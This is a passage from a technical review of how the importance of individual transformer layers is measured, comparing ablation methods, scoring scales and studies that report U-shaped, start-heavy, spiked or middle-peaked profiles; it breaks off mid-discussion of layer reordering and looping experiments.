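# Early, middle and late layer importance in transformers: is the U-shaped profile a general structure?

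## What a transformer layer does and how its importance is measured

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, which usually share one design but differ in their learned weights. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, and Llama-3.3-70B has 80. The simplest way to test how much each layer contributes to the model's output is to disturb one layer at a time and measure how much its predictions worsen. Several research groups have found that the effect is large for the first and last layers and small in between, so a plot of importance against depth looks like the letter U. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reported this for GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. Other experiments give other shapes,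 and it is an open question whether the U belongs to transformers in general or to certain models and certain ways of scoring them. The answer matters to engineers who want to delete layers to make a model cheaper to run, and to researchers who want to know what each part of a network does.

Much depends on what exactly an experimenter removes, and on the scale that turns the damage into a number.

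### From embedding to unembedding

A transformer keeps one vector for each token in the prompt. For a token such as "Barack", the starting vector $h_0$ comes from the embedding, a table with one learned vector for every entry in the vocabulary. This vector has hundreds of components in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer takes its input from these vectors and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

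Each layer has two sublayers. Attention brings in information from the other tokens of the prompt (in these models, only from earlier ones), while the feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ computes

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

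$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. It acts only on the copy that enters the sublayer, so the stream itself is not rescaled. This layout is called pre-normalisation, or pre-norm. The original transformer instead normalised after the addition, $h_{l+1} = \text{Norm}(h_l + F(h_l))$ for each sublayer $F$, so the stream itself was normalised at every step. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) found that the older layout produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, which is why the learning rate had to be raised slowly, and that pre-norm models can train without this precaution. Pre-norm has since become the default, and *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) lists GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA among the models that use it.

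Layers carry numbers from 0, so the last of $L$ layers is layer $L-1$ and its output is $h_L$. Pre-norm models apply one more normalisation here, which, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) explains, controls the magnitude of the final outputs. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

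$$p = \text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

The residual stream carries a token's starting vector directly from the embedding to the unembedding, bypassing every layer. A model with only this path could at best reproduce how often one token follows another in the training text. That is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack", an example Elhage and colleagues use. Anything that depends on the rest of the prompt has to come from the layers.

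### Why a layer can be skipped at all

Substituting each equation into the next gives the final vector as a sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

To skip layer $k$, an experimenter sets $h_{k+1} = h_k$. This removes the layer's term from the sum, and the next layer still receives a vector of the right length that includes the outputs of all the layers before $k$. Skipping a layer is equivalent to setting its output to zero, so the procedure is also called zero ablation.

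The test comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from two trained networks. One was a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Deleting any one of its layers reduced its accuracy to chance. The other was a 110-layer network with residual additions, made up of 54 modules, and hardly any deletion had a noticeable effect on it. The exceptions were the few modules that reduce the image's resolution, and deleting one of those did only modest harm. Veit and colleagues explained the difference by counting the routes a signal can take from input to output. VGG has only one, so deleting any layer breaks it. A residual network with $n$ modules has $2^n$ routes, because the signal can enter or bypass each module,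 and deleting one module leaves half of them intact.

The count of routes makes skipping look safer than it is, because the terms of the sum are not independent. Each layer computes its output from the stream that earlier layers have built up. If $a'_l$ and $m'_l$ stand for the outputs of the later layers once layer $k$ has gone, the final vector changes by

$$\Delta h_L = -(a_k + m_k) + \sum_{l>k} \left[(a'_l + m'_l) - (a_l + m_l)\right]$$

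The term in front of the sum is the deleted layer's own missing contribution. The sum collects the knock-on effects, which can increase the damage or partly compensate for it (called self-repair). *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) argues that deletion ought in general to be very damaging, because the next layer gets a different input from the one it had in training. It argues that deletion should be harmless only where the stream changes slowly from layer to layer, so that $h_{k+1}$ is close to $h_k$ and the next layer's input barely changes. This is a reason to expect little damage from removing a layer with a small output, but not a guarantee, since a later layer may depend on that output.

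### Importance by removal

The importance of layer $k$ by removal is the loss of the model without the layer minus its loss with it:

$$I_k = \mathcal{L}_{\text{without } k} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{with } k}$$

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each actual next token. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Plotting $I_k$ against $k$ gives the model's importance profile.

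One can also score the damaged model against the intact one, with no regard to what the text really said. The usual score for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $P$ is the next-token distribution of the intact model, $Q$ that of the altered one, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. A difference in loss can be negative, because a model sometimes predicts a text better after an intervention, and *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) has a name for layers where this happens, "anti-layers". On a KL plot such a layer would still show a positive score. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, prefer the comparison with the intact model, on the ground that the aim is to explain what the model does, right or wrong.

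A harder problem is choosing what should replace the missing part. The replacement could be zero, the part's average output, or its output on an unrelated input. Any replacement deletes information about the prompt, and the effect of that deletion is what one wants to measure. But a replacement may also do harm by inserting false information or putting later layers in a state that never occurred in training, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To keep spoofing small, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. They tested this on the attention heads and MLP sublayers of GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the average.

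So on that task, most of what zero ablation measured was spoofing. These figures are for parts of layers in one small model, so they can't be applied directly to whole layers. But nothing in the definition makes the share of spoofing equal at every depth, so spoofing may account for some of the high importance measured at either end of a U-shaped profile.

### The same damage on different scales

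Many papers report perplexity in place of loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. If a removal adds $I_k$ to the loss of a model with perplexity $\text{PPL}_0$, then

$$\text{PPL}_k - \text{PPL}_0 = \text{PPL}_0\,(e^{I_k} - 1)$$

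Suppose removing one layer raises perplexity from 10 to 12, and removing another raises it from 10 to 1,000. The perplexity increases are 2 and 990, a ratio of about 1 to 500. The corresponding loss increases are $\ln 1.2 = 0.18$ nats and $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats, a ratio of about 1 to 25.

| Perplexity after removal (10 before) | Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
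| 12 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 4.6 |

Loss and perplexity rank the layers of one model on one text in the same order, but the plotted profiles can look different. On a linear perplexity axis that runs to 1,000, the rises of 0.5 and 2 both look close to zero, although the second is nearly four times the first in loss. If the rise of 2 belongs to the last layer and the rise of 0.5 to a middle layer, the same experiment looks like a U in loss and like a single peak at the start in perplexity. Perplexities this large do occur in practice. Chen and Wei, who score layers by perplexity differences, found that a removal at the very start of the network can push perplexity above 10,000.

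When the damage is small, the fractional rise in perplexity is close to the rise in loss measured in nats. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing layer 5 from GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity from 19.19 to 20.17, an increase of 5.1%, or 0.050 nats of loss. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 together raises perplexity by 22.3%, while the increases from removing each layer separately add up to 17.0%. Some of that gap comes from the perplexity scale, because perplexity would rise by 18.0% if the increases in loss added exactly. The rest comes from interaction between the removals.

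A fixed cut-off in perplexity points is stricter for models with a higher baseline perplexity. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) counts the layers whose removal raises perplexity by less than 0.5 points. This allows the loss to rise by up to 0.095 nats in a model with a baseline perplexity of 5, but only 0.025 nats in one with a baseline of 20. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* instead labels a layer critical if perplexity at least doubles, which is a rise in loss of at least 0.69 nats whatever the baseline. Models also differ in vocabulary size, so Gromov and colleagues divide the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which gives a uniform guess a score of 1 for every model.

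Probability and accuracy can each distort a measurement of layer importance. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how probable the token already was. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes. When Gromov and colleagues removed increasing numbers of layers from Llama-2 models and repaired each pruned model with a little fine-tuning, accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed level and then fell to chance level once about half the layers were gone, while the loss rose slowly and smoothly through the same region. Benchmark results also depend on whether the experimenter scores the probability of supplied answers or the answer that the model writes out.

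### Measures other than removal

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. An experimenter can save activations from "The Louvre is in", insert them one layer at a time into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and measure how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. The resulting layer profile shows where the model processes the difference between the two prompts, but not where it processes what they have in common.

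Reordering keeps every layer but changes the sequence. Lad and colleagues ran layer $l+1$ before layer $l$, which tests whether a layer depends on its position in the stack.

Indirect scores are based on how much a layer changes the stream, and they require no intervention. One such score is the length of $a_l + m_l$ relative to $h_l$. Another is Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output.

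Retraining a model after deleting layers shows how much of the damage remains once the model has had a chance to adapt. Gromov and colleagues delete layers and then briefly fine-tune the model on ordinary web text, a step they call healing.

### Four shapes of profile

Results from all these methods fall roughly into four shapes. This grouping is the reference's own and is not established in the field. The table uses invented numbers for an eight-layer model to show how much the loss rises, in nats, when each layer is removed.

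| Shape | Layers 0 to 7 |
|---|---|
| High at both ends | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 |
| High only at the start | 3.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Isolated spikes | 0.1, 0.1, 2.4, 0.1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Highest in the middle | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.3, 1.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 |

Comparisons between models of different sizes must use relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total, because layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model but in the first third of an 80-layer one. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) mathematically derives another well-known U-shape, the "lost in the middle" effect, which concerns the position of information in the prompt rather than the importance of layers.

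The first row of the table is a smooth U, in which importance falls over several layers and later climbs over several more. A profile of 3.0, then six layers at 0.1, then 1.5 is also high at both ends, so comparing only the ends with the middle would not distinguish the two. But they need different explanations. A smooth U suggests something that varies gradually with depth, while two extreme layers with a flat stretch between them suggest that the layers next to the embedding and unembedding have special functions. Lad and colleagues, for example, treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding.

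## Removing one layer at a time

Lad and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the U. They disturbed each layer in turn in eight models and, in the June 2025 revision of their paper, concluded that the early and final layers matter most. Four were GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers, and four were models with 24 or 32 layers from Pythia, a family of openly released research models. They tested the models on one million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of varied text. They measured the damage by the KL divergence from the intact model and by top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which the altered and intact models gave the highest probability to the same token.

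### Deleting a layer and swapping it with its neighbour

Each layer went through two tests, which form a matched pair. For layer 2 of a six-layer model they look like this:

| Run | Order of layers |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Layer 2 deleted | 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Layers 2 and 3 swapped | 0, 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 |

In both altered runs, layer 3 receives a residual stream without layer 2's output. The runs differ only in whether layer 2 adds its output afterwards. Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation over replacing a layer with its average output because zero ablation keeps layer 3's input the same in both runs.

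With no retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. That range can only describe layers away from the start, because deleting or swapping layer 0 was catastrophic in every model. In those cases, the models spread their probability over many tokens rather than collapsing onto one fixed wrong token. A model that spread it evenly over 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 = 10.8$ nats, so the loss from this kind of failure is large but has a rough ceiling.

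Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so a middle layer's output is still useful when it arrives one step late. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some neighbouring layers can run in either order. But swapping layers 0 and 1 makes the predictions collapse, even though both layers still run and add their outputs. Layer 1 may be unable to use raw embeddings, or layer 0 may be unable to use a stream that layer 1 has already changed, and the swap does not distinguish between these explanations.

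The results for the last layers are less uniform. Swapping the last two layers caused a similar collapse in some of the eight models. These must be Pythia models, since the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. GPT-2's last layer apparently does not have to run last, but that does not make it dispensable. Lad and colleagues found that disturbing either the first or the last layer generally ruined performance on three standard benchmarks. They did not isolate why the two families responded differently to the swap. The families differ in several ways. For example, Pythia computes a layer's attention and MLP in parallel from the same input, while GPT-2 computes them one after the other.

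### The same pattern in translation models

The observation is older than today's language models. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (Wang and Tu, 2020) studied translation models of the original transformer design, in which a six-layer encoder reads the source sentence and a six-layer decoder writes the translation. Each encoder layer has two sublayers. Each decoder layer has an additional one, encoder-attention, which fetches information from the encoder, so the model has $6 \times 2 + 6 \times 3 = 30$ sublayers. Wang and Tu set the output of one sublayer at a time to zero and recorded the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human reference.

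The lower encoder layers, nearest the source text, and the upper decoder layers, nearest the finished translation, mattered most. Two types of sublayer did not follow this pattern. Encoder-attention became more important with height in the decoder, and decoder self-attention, which attends to the words already written, was the least important type overall. A test that removed whole layers would have missed these differences, because it would have removed all three sublayers of each decoder layer together.

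The main pattern held for two language pairs, three random initialisations, a 12-layer model and a wider one. It also held for a model trained with components randomly dropped, which ought to make a network more tolerant of removal. Wang and Tu found fewer unimportant sublayers in models trained on more data, so whether a sublayer is dispensable depends on training as well as position.

Wang and Tu capped every drop in BLEU at 10% of the intact model's BLEU, so we can't tell how high the two ends of the profile rise. A sublayer whose removal lowers BLEU by 10% gets the same score as one whose removal destroys the translation.

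### One crucial layer or several

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on Pile text. They concluded that only the very first layer is crucial and that removing any other layer produces a "nearly imperceptible increase in perplexity", which makes the profile high only at the start. But Lad and colleagues found a U-shaped profile in eight models, including Pythia 6.9B, using the same intervention and text from the same collection.

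The difference in scores is unlikely to explain much. If $P$ is the intact model's distribution and $Q$ the altered model's, the rise in loss is the average of $\log P(x) - \log Q(x)$ over the actual next tokens $x$. The KL divergence averages the same quantity over all possible next tokens, weighted by $P$. The two averages are equal if the intact model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the text.

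The scale of the plot is a more likely cause. The value for layer 0 is so large that the rest of the line can look flat even if removing the last layer does several times as much damage as removing a middle one. Both descriptions of Pythia 6.9B could then be fair, since one is about the huge gap between layer 0 and the other layers, and the other is about a much smaller difference among those other layers.

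Removing one layer at a time has a further weakness, which is that it can't detect layers that back each other up. If either of two layers can do a job, deleting one costs nothing, and both appear useless. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, addressed this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It measures what a layer adds to every possible selection of the others:

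$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ layers, and $v(S)$ is the model's accuracy when only the layers in $S$ run. The fraction weights each $S$ so that $\phi_i$ is layer $i$'s average contribution over all possible orders of adding the layers.

Take an invented three-layer model on a test with four options, where guessing scores 25%. The full model scores 70%, and so does layer 0 together with either of the others. Layer 0 alone scores 40%, and any selection without layer 0 scores 25%. Single removal gives layer 0 an importance of 45 points and the other two an importance of zero. The Shapley calculation adds the layers in each of the six possible orders and records the gain, in percentage points, as each one arrives:

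| Order of adding | Gain from layer 0 | Gain from layer 1 | Gain from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 5 | 5 |

The averages add up to 45 points, the model's whole advantage over guessing, and layers 1 and 2 now get some credit.

Zhang and colleagues estimated a separate Shapley value for each attention and feed-forward sublayer. Llama-3-8B has 64 sublayers, so an exact calculation would need $2^{64}$ tests. They instead removed at most four at a time and sampled only runs of consecutive sublayers, arguing that distant ones interact weakly. This makes their estimate much closer to single removal than a true Shapley value would be, so it is not very surprising that the two methods agreed.

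The tests covered Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B on six question-answering benchmarks. In each model, a few early sublayers, which Zhang and colleagues call cornerstone layers, had much higher Shapley values than the rest. The top three accounted for 29.1% of the total in Llama-3-8B, 37.0% in Llama-3-70B and 37.5% in Mixtral. An even split among 64 sublayers would give any three 4.7%.

| Model | Average drop in accuracy, one cornerstone removed | Average drop, one other sublayer removed |
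|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Removing one cornerstone layer often reduced the Llama models to chance performance, but Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six benchmarks. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each feed-forward network with eight alternatives and runs only some of them for each token. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes it less dependent on any one part.

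Most of the difference between "a few early layers" and the smaller region Belrose and colleagues found is terminology. Each of their three cornerstones is half a layer. In all three models, two of the cornerstones make up layer 0. The third is the feed-forward network of layer 1 in Llama-3-8B and of layer 3 in Llama-3-70B. For Mixtral, the paper's table lists layer 1, but its text lists layer 3.

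Zhang and colleagues found no cornerstone at the output end. Accuracy would barely register a last layer that merely adjusts the probabilities, though.

### Newer open models

The largest recent comparison again finds that layer 0 dominates. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026), Abbes, Islah and colleagues skipped each layer in turn in a range of open models, including Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, and measured the rise in loss on several tasks. In the transformers, skipping layer 0 accounted for about 62% of the summed rise in loss across all single-layer removals. In a 36-layer model, that would leave an average of about 1% for each of the other layers. For Qwen3-8B, they describe a spike at layer 0 and mostly small values after it, with some bumps in the interior layers.

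It is harder to tell from Abbes and colleagues' data whether early layers still matter more when layer 0 is left out. They also fine-tuned each model and measured how much each layer's weights changed. In transformers, the weights changed most near the output. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, layers whose removal did more damage tended to change less during fine-tuning. This negative rank correlation weakened but did not disappear when they excluded layer 0, and they infer a broader division between early and late layers.

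The check is less demanding than it looks because it uses a rank correlation, in which layer 0 counts as one rank however large its spike is. In a 36-layer model, a single layer can contribute at most about 0.08 to such a correlation, so leaving out layer 0 could hardly have eliminated a strong one. The result still suggests that, among the remaining layers of these models, removing earlier layers tends to do more damage.

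Two very large models show the opposite slope. Chen and Wei removed single layers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, both with 80 layers, and measured perplexity on web text. After the first layer, the damage increased with depth. They found the same rise in a pre-norm model they trained themselves on 250 billion tokens. Importance in such a profile is high at both ends, but its lowest point comes soon after layer 0 rather than in the middle, as it would in a smooth U.

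These results do not strictly contradict those of Abbes and colleagues, who report that Llama-3.1-70B also depends heavily on its early layers. If removing layer 0 causes most of the damage, the early layers can matter most as a group even if the damage rises from layer 1 onwards. For the smaller models, though, the slopes after layer 0 seem to differ between the two studies. This could be because Abbes and colleagues measured loss on tasks while Chen and Wei measured perplexity on general text, or because the studies used different models.

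The position of the low point also changes between models of the same depth. In the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* tested 31 layers and found 21 whose removal raised perplexity by less than 0.5 points. Removing layer 12 raised it the least, by 0.22 points. In a Mistral model, layers 23 to 27 were the most removable. These results come from older models, but they show that the low point is not always near the midpoint. A method that always removes layers from around the midpoint would suit Llama-2-7B better than Mistral.

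*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a profile that is highest in the middle. The experiments skipped layers in the Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B base models, and an internal band of layers affected later computation more than the outer layers did. The score measures disturbance inside the network, so a layer can score low and still matter a great deal to the output. It is biased against layers near the output because they have few or no later layers to disturb. That bias cannot explain the low scores of the first layers, which have nearly the whole network after them.

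Removing larger blocks gives a coarser view of the early layers. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) covers Falcon-H1, a hybrid model that combines attention with state-space components, which carry information forward in a running state. Switching off the state-space components in the early third of the layers cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 56.8% to 25.5%, which is about chance. Switching off those in the late third cut it only to 53.8%. Because the early third includes layer 0, this result can't show whether one layer or many caused the drop.

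### A critical core in one small model

*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* makes the more unusual claim that the most important layers form a "critical core" about a third of the way through the network. The evidence comes from SmolLM2-135M, which has 30 layers. That is very deep for a model with 135 million parameters, as GPT-2 Small has 124 million and only 12 layers. The test text was ten English sentences.

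The experiment did not remove layers. It replaced each layer's weights with the average of the weights of the layers on either side, $W_l \leftarrow (W_{l-1} + W_{l+1})/2$, and measured the change in perplexity from a baseline of 22.60. Converting the results to loss makes them easier to compare:

| Layer replaced | Change in perplexity | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2,737% | +3.3 |
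| 2 | +186% | +1.1 |
| 8 | +2,396% | +3.2 |
| 9 | +378% | +1.6 |
| 10 | +9,871% | +4.6 |
| 11 | +63,419% | +6.5 |
| 17 | −0.6% | −0.01 |
| 24 | +115% | +0.8 |
| 27 | +135% | +0.9 |
| 28 | +212% | +1.1 |

Replacing layer 23 reduced performance by 67%, while replacing any other layer reduced it by at most 28%. Among those other layers, the profile has isolated peaks, the tallest at layers 10 and 11, but it is also raised near both ends. It does not measure the importance of the end layers, 0 and 29. Each has only one neighbour, so the formula does not apply, and the 0.0% in the paper's table almost certainly means that neither was replaced. The paper nonetheless classes both as redundant.

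A second experiment in the same paper undermines that label. It added random noise to the weights of 13 of the layers, one at a time. Noise in layer 29 raised perplexity to 1,289, second only to layer 11's 4,323. Layer 10, whose replacement had been destructive, reached only 58.7, about the same as layers 1 and 8. Layer 11 stands out in both tests, but the rest of the core does not remain more important than the layers near the ends.

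Part of the damage in the first experiment may come from what the altered layer writes to the residual stream, which may be more harmful than writing nothing. The paper notes that averaging adjacent layers partly cancels complementary changes in their weights. A high score can therefore mean that the original layer was essential or that its replacement was harmful.

The evidence for the "anti-layers", 14 and 17, is weaker still. Replacing layer 17 improved perplexity by about 0.14 points on ten sentences. Replacing layer 14 made it 5% worse, so the case for calling it an anti-layer depends on the noise test, where perplexity fell to 19.4. With so little text, a few tokens can produce changes like these. The paper lists its use of one model and ten sentences among its limitations. The results are good evidence that SmolLM2-135M is sensitive to changes at layer 11 and a reason to look for similar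 peaks in other models, but they do not establish that transformers generally have a core.

### Zero, average or borrowed output

Most of the studies above use zero ablation. The alternatives are to insert the layer's average output (mean ablation) or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation). To see how the choice affects a profile, split a layer's output into its average $\mu$ and a remainder $\delta$ that varies with the prompt and averages to zero. If $\sigma^2$ is the average squared length of $\delta$, each method moves the residual stream by a different average squared distance:

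| Replacement | Change to the stream | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $-(\mu + \delta)$ | $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2$ |
| Mean | $-\delta$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| Resample | $\delta' - \delta$ | $2\sigma^2$ |

In the last row, $\delta'$ is the varying part of the output on the unrelated text. If one layer has $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 9$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, and another has $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 0$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, zero ablation moves the stream further at the first, with expected squared distances of 10 and 4. Mean ablation reverses the order, with 1 and 4, and so does resampling, with 2 and 8. A larger distance does not always mean more damage, since some directions in the stream matter more than others, but the example shows that the three methods need not rank layers the same way.

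Spoofing, the extra harm done by the replacement itself, also differs by method. Replacing a layer's output with zero removes a constant that later layers may rely on. Belrose and colleagues describe this problem and therefore used averages when they erased single directions from the stream, though their layer-deletion test used plain skipping. An average output keeps the constant but may be untypical. For example, the average of a layer's outputs for "Paris" and "Rome" need not resemble its output for any city. Resampling inserts a vector that the layer does produce, but for a different input, so the stream may carry the embedding of one word and layer 0's output for another.

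There is little direct evidence on whether whole-layer profiles survive the change. Wang and Tu come closest to a positive answer. Besides zeroing each sublayer, they moved its weights back towards their values before training and measured how far they could go before BLEU fell by half a point. The two methods largely agreed. The main exception was the decoder's bottom feed-forward sublayers, which looked important under zeroing but much less so when their weights were moved back. In SmolLM2-135M, by contrast, averaging weights and adding noise gave quite different rankings, although neither is a standard ablation.

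The large effect at layer 0 is the result that most needs such a check. Lad and colleagues, Belrose and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Abbes and colleagues all skipped the layer, so their agreement doesn't show whether the damage comes from lost information or from spoofing. Lad and colleagues think both contribute. If replacing layer 0's output with its average did as much damage as skipping the layer, the likely cause would be the loss of information that varies with the prompt. Much less damage would suggest that skipping the layer does harm by removing the constant part of its output.

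### The profiles compared

The column "Start of the network" separates an effect of layer 0 alone from one that extends to several early layers.

| Study | Model | Method | Score | Start of the network | Overall shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Tu | 6-layer encoder and decoder | Zeroing one sublayer | BLEU, capped | Several low encoder layers; heights unknown | High at both ends, except two sublayer types |
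| Belrose and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Skipping one layer | Loss | Layer 0 alone | High only at the start |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and 70B, Mixtral-8x7B | Skipping sublayers; Shapley estimate | Accuracy | Both halves of layer 0, plus one more early sublayer | High only at the start |
| Lad and colleagues | Four GPT-2, four Pythia | Skipping one layer; swapping neighbours | KL divergence, top-1 agreement | Collapse at layer 0; other early layers above the middle | High at both ends; last-layer swap mild in GPT-2 |
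| Chen and Wei | Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B | Removing one layer | Perplexity | Layer 0 alone | High at both ends, rising from layer 1 |
| Abbes and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama 3 models | Skipping one layer | Loss on tasks | Mostly layer 0; weaker early lean up to 14B | High only at the start |
| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* | Qwen3-4B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B | Skipping one layer | Disturbance of later layers | Low | Highest in the middle |
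| *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* | SmolLM2-135M | Averaging neighbours' weights | Perplexity | Layers 1 and 2 high; layer 0 untested | Isolated spikes, highest at layer 11 |

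## Removing, reordering and repeating several layers

Removing one middle layer from Pythia 6.9B or Llama-3-8B barely worsens the model's performance. The model may still need its middle layers as a group, since the remaining ones may compensate for the missing one.

### Two layers that cover for each other

Suppose a prompt has two plausible next tokens. Layers 14 and 15 each add 4 to the logit of the correct one, and no other layer changes the difference between the two logits. If the correct token's logit is higher by $x$, its probability is $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-x})$.

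| Layers present | Lead of the right token | Its probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 15 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |
| Only one of them | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| Neither | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |

Removing either layer alone raises the loss by 0.018 nats, which would barely show on an importance profile. Removing both raises it by 0.693 nats, about 19 times the sum of the two single removals. Neither layer's output changes here when the other is removed. The single removals have little effect because a lead of 4 already makes the right token almost certain, so a second 4 barely lowers the loss. Self-repair would make the effect of removing layer 14 alone even smaller, because layer 15 would then add more to the lead.

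Removing layers together can also do less damage than the sum of the single removals. If layer 15 only processes something that layer 14 has written, removing either one disables both, and removing the other does no further damage. The damage from single removals therefore puts neither an upper nor a lower limit on the damage from removing a group. In GPT-2 Medium, removing three layers together did only modestly more damage than the sum of the single removals, but three layers are a small part of that model.

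### Six ways to disturb the middle

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, disturbed much larger parts of the stack. They worked mainly with Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, a 24-layer model that reads text in both directions instead of predicting the next token. They picked a group of layers around the centre, left the layers on either side alone, and widened the group step by step until it covered nearly the whole model. In a seven-layer model with layers 2 to 4 as the group, their six treatments would look like this:

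| Treatment | What runs between layers 1 and 5 | Harm (1 = least) |
|---|---|---|
| Looped parallel | 2, 3 and 4 side by side, outputs averaged, three times over | 1 |
| Random order | For example 4, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Reverse order | 4, 3, 2 | 3 |
| Parallel | 2, 3 and 4 side by side, outputs averaged, once | 4 |
| Skip | Nothing | 5 |
| Middle repeat | 3, 3, 3 | 6 |

For Llama2-7B, harm is the drop in the median of five benchmark scores, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model. Llama2-7B's weights stayed frozen, but BERT's standard evaluation includes some fine-tuning, so BERT could adapt to each new arrangement of layers. Sun and colleagues also tested BERT with its weights frozen, training only an added output layer. In that test, the looped parallel version sometimes scored higher than the intact model.

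Running the middle layers in the wrong order did less harm than removing them. In a reversed stack, a layer gets its input from one that originally came after it, which never happened in training, but it still contributes something useful. Order matters somewhat, because random orders did better than the reverse order. Unlike reversal, a random shuffle keeps some pairs of layers in their original order, half of them on average.

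Looping the parallel layers helped a good deal, and the arithmetic suggests a simple reason. If $f_l(h)$ is what layer $l$ adds to the stream $h$, then averaging the outputs of $M$ layers gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l}\left(h + f_l(h)\right) = h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l} f_l(h)$$

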